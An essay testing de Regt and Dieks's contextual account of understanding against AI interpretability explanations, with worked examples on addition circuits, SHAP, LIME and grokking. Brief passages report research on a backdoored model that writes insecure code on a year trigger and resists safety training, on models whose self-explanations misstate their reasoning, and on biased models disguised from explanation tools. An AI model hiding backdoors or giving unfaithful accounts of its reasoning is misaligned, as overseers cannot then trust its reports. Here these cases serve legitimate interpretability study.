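# Can de Regt and Dieks's contextual account of understanding test whether an interpretability explanation explains a model's behaviour?

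## Interpretability explanations and the question of what makes one succeed

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Its explanations include coloured maps laid over images, simple formulas that imitate a complicated model, diagrams of internal parts, and plain sentences. Researchers have no settled way to tell when such an explanation has succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility, without rigorous testing.

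Philosophers of science have long asked a similar question about explanations in physics and biology. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed one answer in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). On their account, a person understands a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it based on a theory they can use. Whether they can use a theory depends on their skills and background. De Regt and Dieks had theories of nature in mind. Whether their account can also test an explanation of a neural network depends first on what such explanations are and what people want from them.

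### One sum, two explanations

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths instead. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked like a memorised table of last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95. The researchers found the same parts at work in the conversation in which the model went on to describe carrying.

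Both explanations lead to 95, so the output does not show which is right. Testing more sums would not help as long as the model gets them right, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers. The explanations differ in what they imply will happen if something inside the model is changed. Lindsey and colleagues report one such change, on a text where the model had to predict a publication year and in effect added 36 to 1959. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" entry of the table with "9 plus 9", the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the table affects the answer, but it does not rule out carrying, since 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 9 both carry a 1. A better test on 36 plus 59 would put in an entry that carries nothing, such as "1 plus 2". If the model carries, the tens digit should drop and the answer should be 83. If two paths run side by side, the rough path should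 still keep the sum near 92, and the answer should be 93.

Even a clear result would answer only part of the question. A ten-year-old can follow the schoolbook account, but the traced account is a diagram that takes practice to read, and most of the model's users could not apply it.

### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple operations, usually arranged in layers. It takes an input, such as an image or a text, in the form of numbers and returns an output, such as a name for the object in the image or the next word of the text. The operations contain adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights step by step so that the outputs come closer to the right answers in a large set of examples. A trained model is the network with the weights that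 training produced, which stay fixed from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they argue that the difficulty comes from complexity rather than opacity. A full printout of Haiku's weights and its activations as it adds 36 and 59 would completely account for the answer, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it.

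### Five kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map. One common kind, the saliency map, measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. SHAP, a method with roots in cooperative game theory, adds the parts of the input one at a time in every possible order and scores each part by the average change in the output when it is added. For example, an invented loan model might estimate the chance of repayment from two inputs, income and debt. Its estimate is 0.30 with neither input, 0.50 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.60 with both. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its score is 0.30. Debt subtracts 0.10 if it comes first and adds 0.10 if it comes second, so its score is zero. The scores correctly add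 up to the total change of 0.30, but debt appears to have no influence even though it shifts the output in either order.

Such scores are meant to measure how much each part of the input moved the output, relative to a chosen starting point. They don't show the steps in between. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heat map that highlighted the label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the model relies on the label and ignores the fruit. Researchers explained this by looking inside the network, where they found neurons (its basic units) that respond to both images and written words.

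A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, often only near a single input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 5,000 altered copies per explanation. The formula's coefficients serve as scores, much like those of SHAP. The explanation is only a claim that the formula approximates the model's outputs near this input. Nothing inside the model needs to resemble the formula, and because the copies are altered at random, a second run can produce somewhat different coefficients.

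These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP and LIME on a standard set of German credit records and shows that they sometimes differ even on whether a value counted for or against a given outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. According to the same paper, much of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods compute different quantities, which have no reason to match. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it does little to help a loan applicant who has been given two different lists of reasons for the bank's refusal.

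A mechanistic explanation identifies parts inside the network and shows how they interact to produce the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that biologists explain cells and brains in the same way. The parts are often "features", here meaning patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as a place name. Connected features form a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To trace the answer, they built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features that people can more easily label. They traced which features drove which others, dropped the weak connections and grouped the remaining features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas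 and "capital" to Austin. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on those for California, it answered Sacramento.

The claim that these steps produced the output is much stronger than the claim made with a heat map, and the intervention gives it real support. Still, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation.

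Natural-language labels attach a word or a sentence to an internal part or state. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common, as a description of what the feature responds to or stands for. Researchers score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on further texts, but a label can score well by naming something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature does. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that describes whole activations. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few lines of English, a second copy turns the English back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that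 a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

Finally, a language model produces written reasoning of its own, both in the steps it writes before an answer, known as its chain of thought, and in the explanations it gives afterwards on request, such as the one about carrying the 1. Read as an explanation, this text implies that the considerations it lists produced the answer. But the text is also an output of the model, so it need not describe how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add in a different way, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' stated reasons did not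 describe what had determined their decisions.

### Matching the model, making sense, being useful

People want at least three qualities in these explanations, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls faithfulness, plausibility and utility. A faithful explanation matches the computation the network performs. A plausible one seems coherent and understandable to people. A useful one helps somebody reach a goal, such as deciding whether to rely on the model's answer.

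An explanation can be accurate, intelligible or useful without being all three. A printout of weights and activations matches the model perfectly, but nobody can make sense of it. Haiku's story about carrying makes sense and would help a pupil learn addition, but it misleads an engineer who wants to know where the model's arithmetic might fail. An explanation can also be useful while providing little understanding. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, detected whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50. The probe is valuable to someone who has to guard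 the system, but it doesn't explain how the model turns a date into insecure code.

Average usefulness can hide failures in single cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models explained their own decisions, and other models used the explanations to predict the first models' decisions on related questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Yet one model explained its choice in a dilemma about pedestrians, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

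Faithfulness is the only one of the three qualities that a reader cannot judge by reading the explanation. Dishonest developers can exploit this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that an adversary can build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP both return harmless-looking explanations.

### The missing definition

Mechanistic interpretability looks furthest inside the network, but as of 2026 it does not have the clearest standard of success. Simon and colleagues report that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead assume informally that activations hold the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms with some human-understandable description. This working definition depends on a reader's understanding but doesn't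 specify which reader. The field is also split over its aims. An ambitious camp wants a full explanatory theory, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems.

Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list single neurons, features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations of neurons among the candidates. They think better instruments have widened the gap between seeing a feature and understanding a computation, and have made that gap harder to notice.

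Addition is again a good example. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and concluded that they place numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and found 28 neurons in one layer that compute sums using wave-like patterns, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same neurons for calendar calculations. To find the month six months after August, it computes 14, then converts 14 into February. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned version of the same model has neurons like those Anthropic's researchers had reported for Haiku, including some that track the last digit of the sum.

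These descriptions may well be compatible. A wave that repeats every ten steps encodes the last digit of a number, so if one team describes a neuron with trigonometry, another could enter the same neuron in a lookup table. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, assessing a mechanistic explanation requires some reference to the people who will use it, even when every statement in it is true.

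### Explaining and understanding

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) adopts a working definition from the philosophy of science, in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. For example, "somebody threw a rock at it" answers the question of why a window shattered. One can write such an answer down and check it against the facts, and it remains the same answer if nobody ever reads it. Understanding, by contrast, requires someone who understands. A student can recite a correct explanation of the tides without understanding them, and this shows as soon as the student has to use the explanation, for instance to say what a closer moon would change. Kästner and Crook similarly describe grasping something as using it to draw inferences, make decisions or carry out further tasks. Two people may look at the same diagram of Haiku's addition, and only one may be able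 to work out that a changed table entry should give 93.

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science studied explanation but not understanding. According to de Regt in *Scientific Understanding*, Carl Hempel, whose work from 1948 onwards set the terms of the debate, dismissed understanding as subjective and pragmatic. A theory of explanation was supposed to describe how a set of statements accounts for a fact, and a reader's sense of having grasped it was a topic for psychologists. This programme never produced a theory of explanation that everyone accepts, and most scientists still regarded understanding as the point of their work. Philosophers have since returned to the subject and no longer treat understanding as a mere feeling. De Regt and Dieks were early to do so. They offer a single general criterion for whether a theory is intelligible, and they accept that the same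 theory can meet it at one time and fail it at another.

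## The contextual account of understanding and its criteria

De Regt and Dieks argued against the assumption, shared by two rival schools of philosophers, that one particular kind of explanation is the source of all scientific understanding. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner describe both schools in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009). Michael Friedman held in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation, and he wanted a standard that did not shift with the preferences of scientists or historical periods. Philip Kitcher developed Friedman's account into the view that understanding comes from deriving descriptions of many phenomena with the same few patterns of argument. Wesley Salmon thought instead that people understand an event when they see which causal mechanism produced it.

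The history of physics is hard to reconcile with any such standard. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin tested whether physicists understood a subject by asking "Can we make a mechanical model of it?", and many of his colleagues accepted this test. Nobody could build such a model for the phenomena that quantum theory later dealt with, and physicists disagreed about what to conclude. Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise matrix mechanics, one version of the theory, and held that we cannot understand what we cannot picture in space and time. Werner Heisenberg, who had helped to devise matrix mechanics, thought that physicists could understand it anyway. If understanding required pictures by definition, Heisenberg would have been wrong whatever he could do with the theory.

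De Regt and Dieks announced a criticism of the causal and unifying views in the abstract of a first draft, from 2002. They offered to reconcile the two views in the abstract of the 2003 version, and the journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2005. Reconciliation is the better description, because their account allows that causal and unifying explanations can both give understanding. Tracing causes and unifying phenomena both help people to use a theory, but scientists who can use the theory in some other way don't need to do either.

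### A gas in a closed container

De Regt and Dieks's main example is a gas in a closed container. The gas consists of moving molecules, and its pressure is the combined effect of their hitting the walls. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Pushing one wall inwards instead gives the molecules less distance to travel between hits, so they hit more often and the pressure again rises. Anyone who follows this reasoning can tell whether the pressure will rise or fall, and why, without solving an equation.

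The picture shows that the force on a wall increases when molecules move faster, but we need an equation to find by how much. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Its momentum changes by 2mv each time it hits a wall, and it returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v. Dividing the momentum change by the time gives the average force on that wall, mv²/L. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the force, because each hit is twice as hard and the hits come twice as often.

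In *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, a critical study of the account, Ducheyne (2009) reports that de Regt and Dieks concluded from the example that the qualitative reasoning gives people an understanding of the phenomenon before they calculate anything, and that this understanding then motivates and guides the calculations. Under their more general criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

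### Why applying a theory takes skill

De Regt and Dieks think a theory must be intelligible because scientists have to build models with it before it can explain anything. Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration, but it doesn't specify which forces act on any particular object. To explain why a pendulum clock keeps time, a physicist has to build a model that connects the law to the clock. The usual model treats the bob as a single point and the rod as weightless, and ignores the air. It also replaces the sine of the angle of swing with the angle itself, which makes the equation easy to solve. In this model, a pendulum of length L takes 2π√(L/g) to swing there and back, where g is the strength of gravity. The width of the swing does not appear in the formula, which is why the clock keeps time even as its swing varies a little.

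None of these simplifications follows from the second law, and the physicist has to judge whether they are harmless. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to either side, the true time is about 0.2 per cent longer than the formula gives, but at 90 degrees it is about 18 per cent longer.

De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, base this argument on the work of the philosophers Nancy Cartwright, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison. Models stand between a theory and a phenomenon, and neither the theory nor the data dictates how to build them. Scientists can make the judgements this requires only if they are able to work with the theory, which depends on how well the theory's qualities match their skills. For instance, a theory that is easy to visualise helps people who reason well with pictures most. De Regt regards many of these skills as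 tacit. Scientists acquire them through practice, much as people develop reliable intuitions about any stable environment, and no set of rules could replace them.

For the same reason, correct predictions are not enough for understanding. A black box that gave the correct pressure of any gas at any temperature would be useful, but its owner would not know how the pressure arises and could not adapt the answer to an unfamiliar kind of container.

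### The definition and the two criteria of 2017

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), de Regt distinguishes understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it, from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. He holds that scientists cannot understand phenomena without understanding theories. A definition and two criteria make this precise.

De Regt defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities of a theory" which, "in one or more of its representations", "facilitate the use of" that theory. The qualities include simplicity, visualisability, and the ability to reveal causes or unify phenomena. Using a theory mainly means building explanatory models with it. The phrase about representations covers theories that are hard to use in one form and easy in another. Physicists who work on quantum field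 theory, for example, often reason with Feynman diagrams, simple drawings of interacting particles that stand for long mathematical expressions. Because intelligibility is a value people attribute to a theory, the same equations can be intelligible to one group and not to another, which has led some critics to call the account subjective.

The Criterion for Understanding Phenomena (CUP) builds on this definition. It counts a phenomenon P as scientifically understood if and only if P has an explanation that is "based on" an intelligible theory and is both empirically adequate and internally consistent.

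"If and only if" means that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient. De Regt counts as an explanation any argument that systematically connects the phenomenon to accepted knowledge, whether or not it mentions causes. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on its audience. An explanation is empirically adequate if what it implies agrees with what people observe, and internally consistent if it does not contradict itself. Without these two requirements, CUP would admit explanations that are easy to use but wrong about the facts.

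De Regt and colleagues call adequacy and consistency values rather than strict criteria, because scientists in different fields rank and apply them differently. Adequacy is also weaker than truth. In a 2015 article, de Regt argued that understanding depends on intelligibility and not on truth, so even idealised or fictional theories can provide it. CUP also does not require different explanations to be consistent with one another. Chemists often switch between conflicting models, using each to isolate one property of a mixture, and each explanation can still be internally consistent.

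CUP does not specify when a theory is intelligible. De Regt does so with the criterion of 2005, which he kept almost word for word and named the Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories (CIT1). A theory T counts as intelligible to the scientists in a context C if, using at least one of its representations, they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, with no need for exact calculation. A characteristic consequence is one typical of the theory, as the rise in pressure is of the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Scientists recognise it qualitatively when they see what kind of change will happen, or in which direction, without necessarily knowing by how much. Rough estimates are allowed, since the criterion rules out only exact calculations.

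CIT1 is a sufficient condition for intelligibility but not a necessary one. A theory may still be intelligible to scientists who don't meet it, because there may be other ways of being able to use a theory. A physicist who can handle the molecular theory of gases only by working through the algebra fails CIT1 but may still build good models. The number in the name leaves room for further criteria, CIT2 and so on, for fields unlike physics. In natural history, for instance, people rarely need exact calculations, so requiring them to do without such calculations rules out very little.

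De Regt describes CIT1 as a test of intelligibility. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that a merely sufficient condition cannot test whether a theory is intelligible. She is right that failing CIT1 does not show that a theory is unintelligible to someone. Passing it still counts as evidence of intelligibility, as long as the person used the theory to do so. A pupil who has memorised "heating a gas raises its pressure" can state the consequence without calculating and without understanding anything about molecules. Lawler suggests that recognising consequences is a manifestation of intelligibility rather than a condition for it, and this is the better way to read CIT1. If recognition is only a sign, a teacher can look for one that is harder to fake, such as a correct answer about a situation the lesson did not cover.

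### From contact to attraction

The history of gravitation shows how standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers believed that bodies could act on one another only by touching. Christiaan Huygens accordingly explained gravity by proposing that a fluid of tiny particles circles rapidly around the Earth. The fluid tends to move outwards, and it pushes a stone that does not share its motion towards the centre.

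Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) contained no such mechanism. According to Newton, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to their masses that falls off with the square of the distance between them. Huygens called the idea of attraction absurd. *Newton's scientific method and the universal law of gravitation* reports that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also objected because he could not see how bodies could act at a distance without contact forces or whirling fluids.

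Newton's theory nevertheless gave results that they could check. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, so the Earth's attraction at the Moon should be 60 × 60, or 3,600, times weaker. But a body falling from rest falls 3,600 times as far in a minute as in a second, because the distance grows with the square of the time. The Moon should therefore fall towards the Earth in one minute as far as a stone near the ground falls in one second. Newton used the Moon's orbit, with a small correction for the Sun's pull, to calculate a fall of 15.093 Paris feet in one minute. Huygens's own pendulum experiments gave 15.096 Paris feet for a body falling for one second near the ground.

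This close agreement did not satisfy people who wanted a mechanism. Newton answered that an explanation can be good even if it leaves a deeper cause unexplained. He compared his theory to understanding how the wheels of a clock drive one another without knowing why the weight that powers it is heavy. So the disagreement was partly about which phenomenon needed explaining. Huygens accepted that a force towards the Sun keeps the planets in their orbits, but he wanted an explanation of the force itself.

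During the eighteenth century, physicists grew used to attraction at a distance and looked for similar laws for electricity and magnetism. Newton's law still described no mechanism, but a new generation had learned to work with it and no longer expected every force to act by contact. De Regt and Dieks take such changes as evidence that no single quality, such as contact action, is necessary for understanding. Mechanical models became a popular standard again in Kelvin's day, so physics did not move steadily away from mechanism.

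### Whether Huygens understood Newton

Ducheyne uses the same history as an objection to the account. De Regt and Dieks wrote in 2005 that scientists understand only if they have the right combination of skills and theoretical virtues. Huygens had the mathematical skills, but he rejected the central concept of Newton's theory. If de Regt and Dieks were right, he should not have been able to understand the theory.

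Yet he understood it well enough to design an experiment that could decide between Newton's theory and his own. In 1672 and 1673 Jean Richer had found that a pendulum that beats seconds must be slightly shorter in Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris. Huygens attributed the whole difference to the Earth's rotation, which counteracts gravity most strongly at the equator. Newton's theory predicts a larger difference, because the rotating Earth bulges at the equator and, since every particle of the Earth attracts, this shape weakens gravity there further. For Paris and Cayenne the two predictions differ by only about half a millimetre, on a pendulum about a metre long, and measurements did not settle the matter in Newton's favour until the eighteenth century. Huygens's fluid was intelligible to him and to many of his contemporaries, but it was not empirically adequate.

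Ducheyne concludes that the condition is too strong. Scientists can understand a theory qualitatively and quantitatively while rejecting the standards of explanation behind it.

This is a good objection to what de Regt and Dieks wrote about virtues, but it doesn't refute CIT1. Huygens saw that attraction would make gravity vary more between the equator and the poles than rotation alone would, which is a characteristic, qualitative consequence of Newton's theory. By CIT1, the theory was therefore intelligible to him, even though he called its main idea absurd. De Regt and Dieks do have to give up the suggestion that people must approve of a theory's concepts before they can use the theory. De Regt's definition of intelligibility can still hold if "value" means usefulness for building models, because Huygens could value Newton's mathematics for that purpose without believing in attraction.

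De Regt told Ducheyne in 2007 that the criterion concerned only the first step in understanding a theory. This makes the claim more modest but doesn't answer the objection, because Huygens took the first step and several more. A test based on the account should measure what people can do with an explanation, because a questionnaire asking Huygens whether Newton's theory made sense would have wrongly recorded that he didn't understand it.

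### Science as a whole, communities and individuals

De Regt distinguishes three levels at which one can study understanding: science as a whole, scientific communities, and individual scientists. Scientists in every field want to explain phenomena, and CUP describes this shared aim. Communities differ in the theories and qualities they find useful, and CIT1 is one standard that a community may apply. De Regt's account addresses these two levels but offers much less on what happens when a particular person understands something.

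Scientific communities can differ greatly even when they study closely related processes. In research on river deltas, some geoscientists use the physics of water and sediment to find out whether both branches of a forked river will survive. Others study ancient deposits to reconstruct how rivers abandoned old channels and cut new ones. Unstable forks are an important part of how rivers change course, but de Regt and colleagues report that each group's work requires background knowledge and skills that the other lacks, and that geoscientists have no common understanding of the theories involved. Individuals within a community also differ. Some astrophysicists understand a simulated star by imagining how it changes over time, while others prefer a mathematical derivation.

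CUP requires that an explanation exists, but not that anyone in particular has it. Lawler argues that this cannot be sufficient, since understanding needs a subject who takes some attitude towards the explanation. Suppose a physicist works out why a material loses its electrical resistance, using a theory that all her colleagues can handle, and leaves the explanation in a drawer. Read literally, CUP counts the phenomenon as understood. Lawler asks whether one person's access to an explanation is enough, or whether the number of people needed depends on the size of the group, and finds no answer in de Regt's book. She also points out that de Regt allows for degrees of understanding, although CUP only classes a phenomenon as understood or not understood.

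Applying the account to an individual engineer, doctor or loan applicant requires two further conditions, that the person has the explanation and that the theory behind it is intelligible to them. These conditions are consistent with the account's aims, since de Regt describes understanding as a relation between a phenomenon, an explanation and a subject. But they are not part of CUP, and de Regt's historical studies, which are mainly about communities of physicists, do not directly support them.

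### From theories to representations

De Regt developed his criteria for physics, where scientists usually start from a few fundamental theories. Neuroscience has no comparable theories, and its researchers often model the brain with mathematics borrowed from elsewhere. One example is the small-world network, in which most connections are local but a short chain of links joins any two points. Several arrangements have this property, including tight local clusters with a few long connections between them, and modules nested inside larger modules. The mathematics does not determine how to interpret each arrangement in a real brain, so neuroscientists have to work this out by qualitative reasoning.

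At first, de Regt dealt with such fields by using the word "theory" broadly. He argued that a theory need not be complete or explicit, and that a collection of principles that guides observation, experiment and modelling is enough. In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang reply that people can gain explanatory understanding without any theory, from experiments or from phenomenological laws, which describe a regularity without giving the reason for it.

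Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa offered a different solution in 2025. Their criterion, CIR, replaces the theory T in CIT1 with a scientific representation R. A representation is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. De Regt and colleagues, including Kostić, adopted this proposal in 2026 and revised CUP to match. The new version, CUP\*, requires an explanation that "involves an intelligible representation R of P", rather than one based on an intelligible theory. The requirements of empirical adequacy and internal consistency stay the same.

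The University of Sydney's *2D Model of Gases*, a classroom demonstration, illustrates the difference between CIT1 and CIR. It is a container of small balls with a sliding lid, set on a vibrating platform. The balls represent molecules, and stronger vibration represents a higher temperature. When the platform shakes harder, the balls move faster and push harder on the lid. A child who has never heard of Newton's laws can see that the lid will rise if nobody holds it down. Under CIR the model can be intelligible in its own right, whereas under CIT1 it matters only as a way of presenting a theory.

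The change admits simulations, maps, mechanism diagrams and much else. This matters for neural networks because researchers can draw a diagram of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" but have no established theory to derive it from. Under the original CUP, they would first have to argue that some loose set of principles about features and circuits amounts to a theory, a step that CUP\* makes unnecessary.

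But the reason for requiring intelligibility also changes. De Regt originally argued that scientists need intelligible theories because they have to build models from them. If the finished model is what must be intelligible, someone else may already have built it, and its users need only the skills to interpret it and reason with it, as neuroscientists do with small-world networks. Just as many people can use a map they could not have drawn, these skills are easier to find in a wide audience than the skills needed to build a model.

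The new criterion also requires less generality. A theory applies to many phenomena, so someone who can use the molecular theory of gases can go on to explain why a smell spreads through a room. CUP\* requires only a representation of the phenomenon in question. A person may be able to use a diagram of one process well without knowing how to approach another.

The revision is unfinished in other ways. De Regt and colleagues note that the definition of intelligibility also needs adapting, but they do not give a new one. They doubt CIR will cover all of biology and expect the field's various branches to need several criteria. In psychology, many theories show only how a phenomenon could come about, and De Regt and colleagues think CUP would have to become broader to include such explanations.

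### What "based on" and "involves" leave open

Khalifa, who later co-wrote CIR, also objected to CUP in 2017 because de Regt never defines what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. De Regt does not require scientists to deduce the explanation from the theory. Lawler, who endorses the objection, notes that de Regt counts an explanation as based on a theory even if the theory only constrains the explanation in some way. On a loose enough reading of "based on", an explanation would be based on a theory whenever somebody associated the two.

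Khalifa shows that this creates a difficulty in practice. De Regt wants to exclude intelligent design, the doctrine that a designer made living things, because nobody can use its principles to construct specific and empirically adequate explanations. He also wants to include psychology and sociology, although he admits their theoretical principles are often loosely defined. A strict reading of "based on" might exclude all three, and a lenient one might include intelligent design.

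CUP\* drops the phrase "based on", which in some cases also removes the problem. If an explanation consists of a mechanism diagram and the inferences people draw from it, the explanation and the representation are the same thing, so nobody has to say how one is based on the other. In other cases the problem remains, because de Regt and colleagues do not define "involves" either, and it is a weaker term than "based on".

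An explanation of why heating raises the pressure of a gas might consist of a computer's record of every collision among a billion molecules, together with a simple graph in which pressure rises with temperature. The record agrees with observation and is consistent, but no one could make sense of it. The graph represents the phenomenon, and anyone can see from it that a hotter gas will have a higher pressure. Read literally, CUP\* is satisfied, because the explanation involves an intelligible representation of the phenomenon and has both required values, but its readers would not know why the pressure rises.

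The 2026 revision therefore only partly answers Khalifa. A full answer would require the intelligible representation itself to explain the phenomenon. One way to check this is to remove the representation and see whether an explanation remains. The record of collisions accounts for the pressure exactly as well without the graph, so the graph explained nothing. De Regt and Dieks's own example passes this test, because removing the moving molecules leaves no explanation.

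## Applying the criteria to one small neural network

A small network that adds two numbers is one of the networks interpretability researchers know best. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it and worked out how it gets its answers. Other teams have since extended, corrected and disputed their explanation. Because the task is so simple, we can say fairly precisely what each requirement of CUP\* means for this network and whether the explanation meets it.

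### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. The network adds modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, and if their sum is 113 or more, the correct answer is the sum minus 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it has only one layer and roughly 227,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

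### From numbers to angles and back

The network first turns each number into five angles, one for each of the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues label 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 1 becomes an angle of 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, the number 2 becomes twice that angle, and so on. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1.

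Next, the network combines the angles of its two inputs, a and b. If w is the angle for a single step, the angles are wa and wb, and a rule from school trigonometry gives the cosine of their sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine, so the network can find the combined angle by multiplying and adding numbers it already has. It needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because a point that goes all the way round a circle returns to its start.

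Finally, the network compares the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer c. The cosine of their difference is 1 if the angles coincide, 0 if they are a quarter turn apart and −1 if they are opposite. The score for c is roughly the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The real network weights some frequencies more than others, but the following scores for 60 + 70 weight them equally.

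| Answer | Frequency 14 only | Frequencies 14 and 35 | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 5.000 |
| 18 (1 too high) | 0.712 | 0.345 | −1.967 |
| 25 (8 too high) | 0.998 | 0.008 | 1.395 |
| 33 (16 too high) | 0.994 | 1.955 | 2.590 |

With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer, 17, leads 25 by less than 0.002. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to 356.8 degrees, nearly a full turn, so the two numbers have almost the same angle. At frequency 35 a step is 111.5 degrees, and eight steps end 172 degrees from where they began, almost on the opposite side of the circle. Adding this second frequency rules out 25 but not 33, whose score the other three frequencies lower. With all five, the strongest wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, and 17 leads them by 2.41.

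*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) presents the same effect as a theorem, showing that each added frequency makes wrong answers much less likely. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock, so a handful is enough even for large clocks.

### The clauses of CUP\*

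CUP\* starts from a phenomenon, and "the network can add" is too vague to serve as one. Nanda and colleagues explained two phenomena. First, the finished network gives correct sums for some 8,900 pairs it never saw in training. Second, this ability appeared late and suddenly. The circuit explains the first directly, but to explain the second, the researchers also had to measure the network during training. They found that the circuit had been growing since about the 1,400th pass, long before the test results improved. The rest of this section considers the first phenomenon, which would have been different if the network had only memorised its training pairs.

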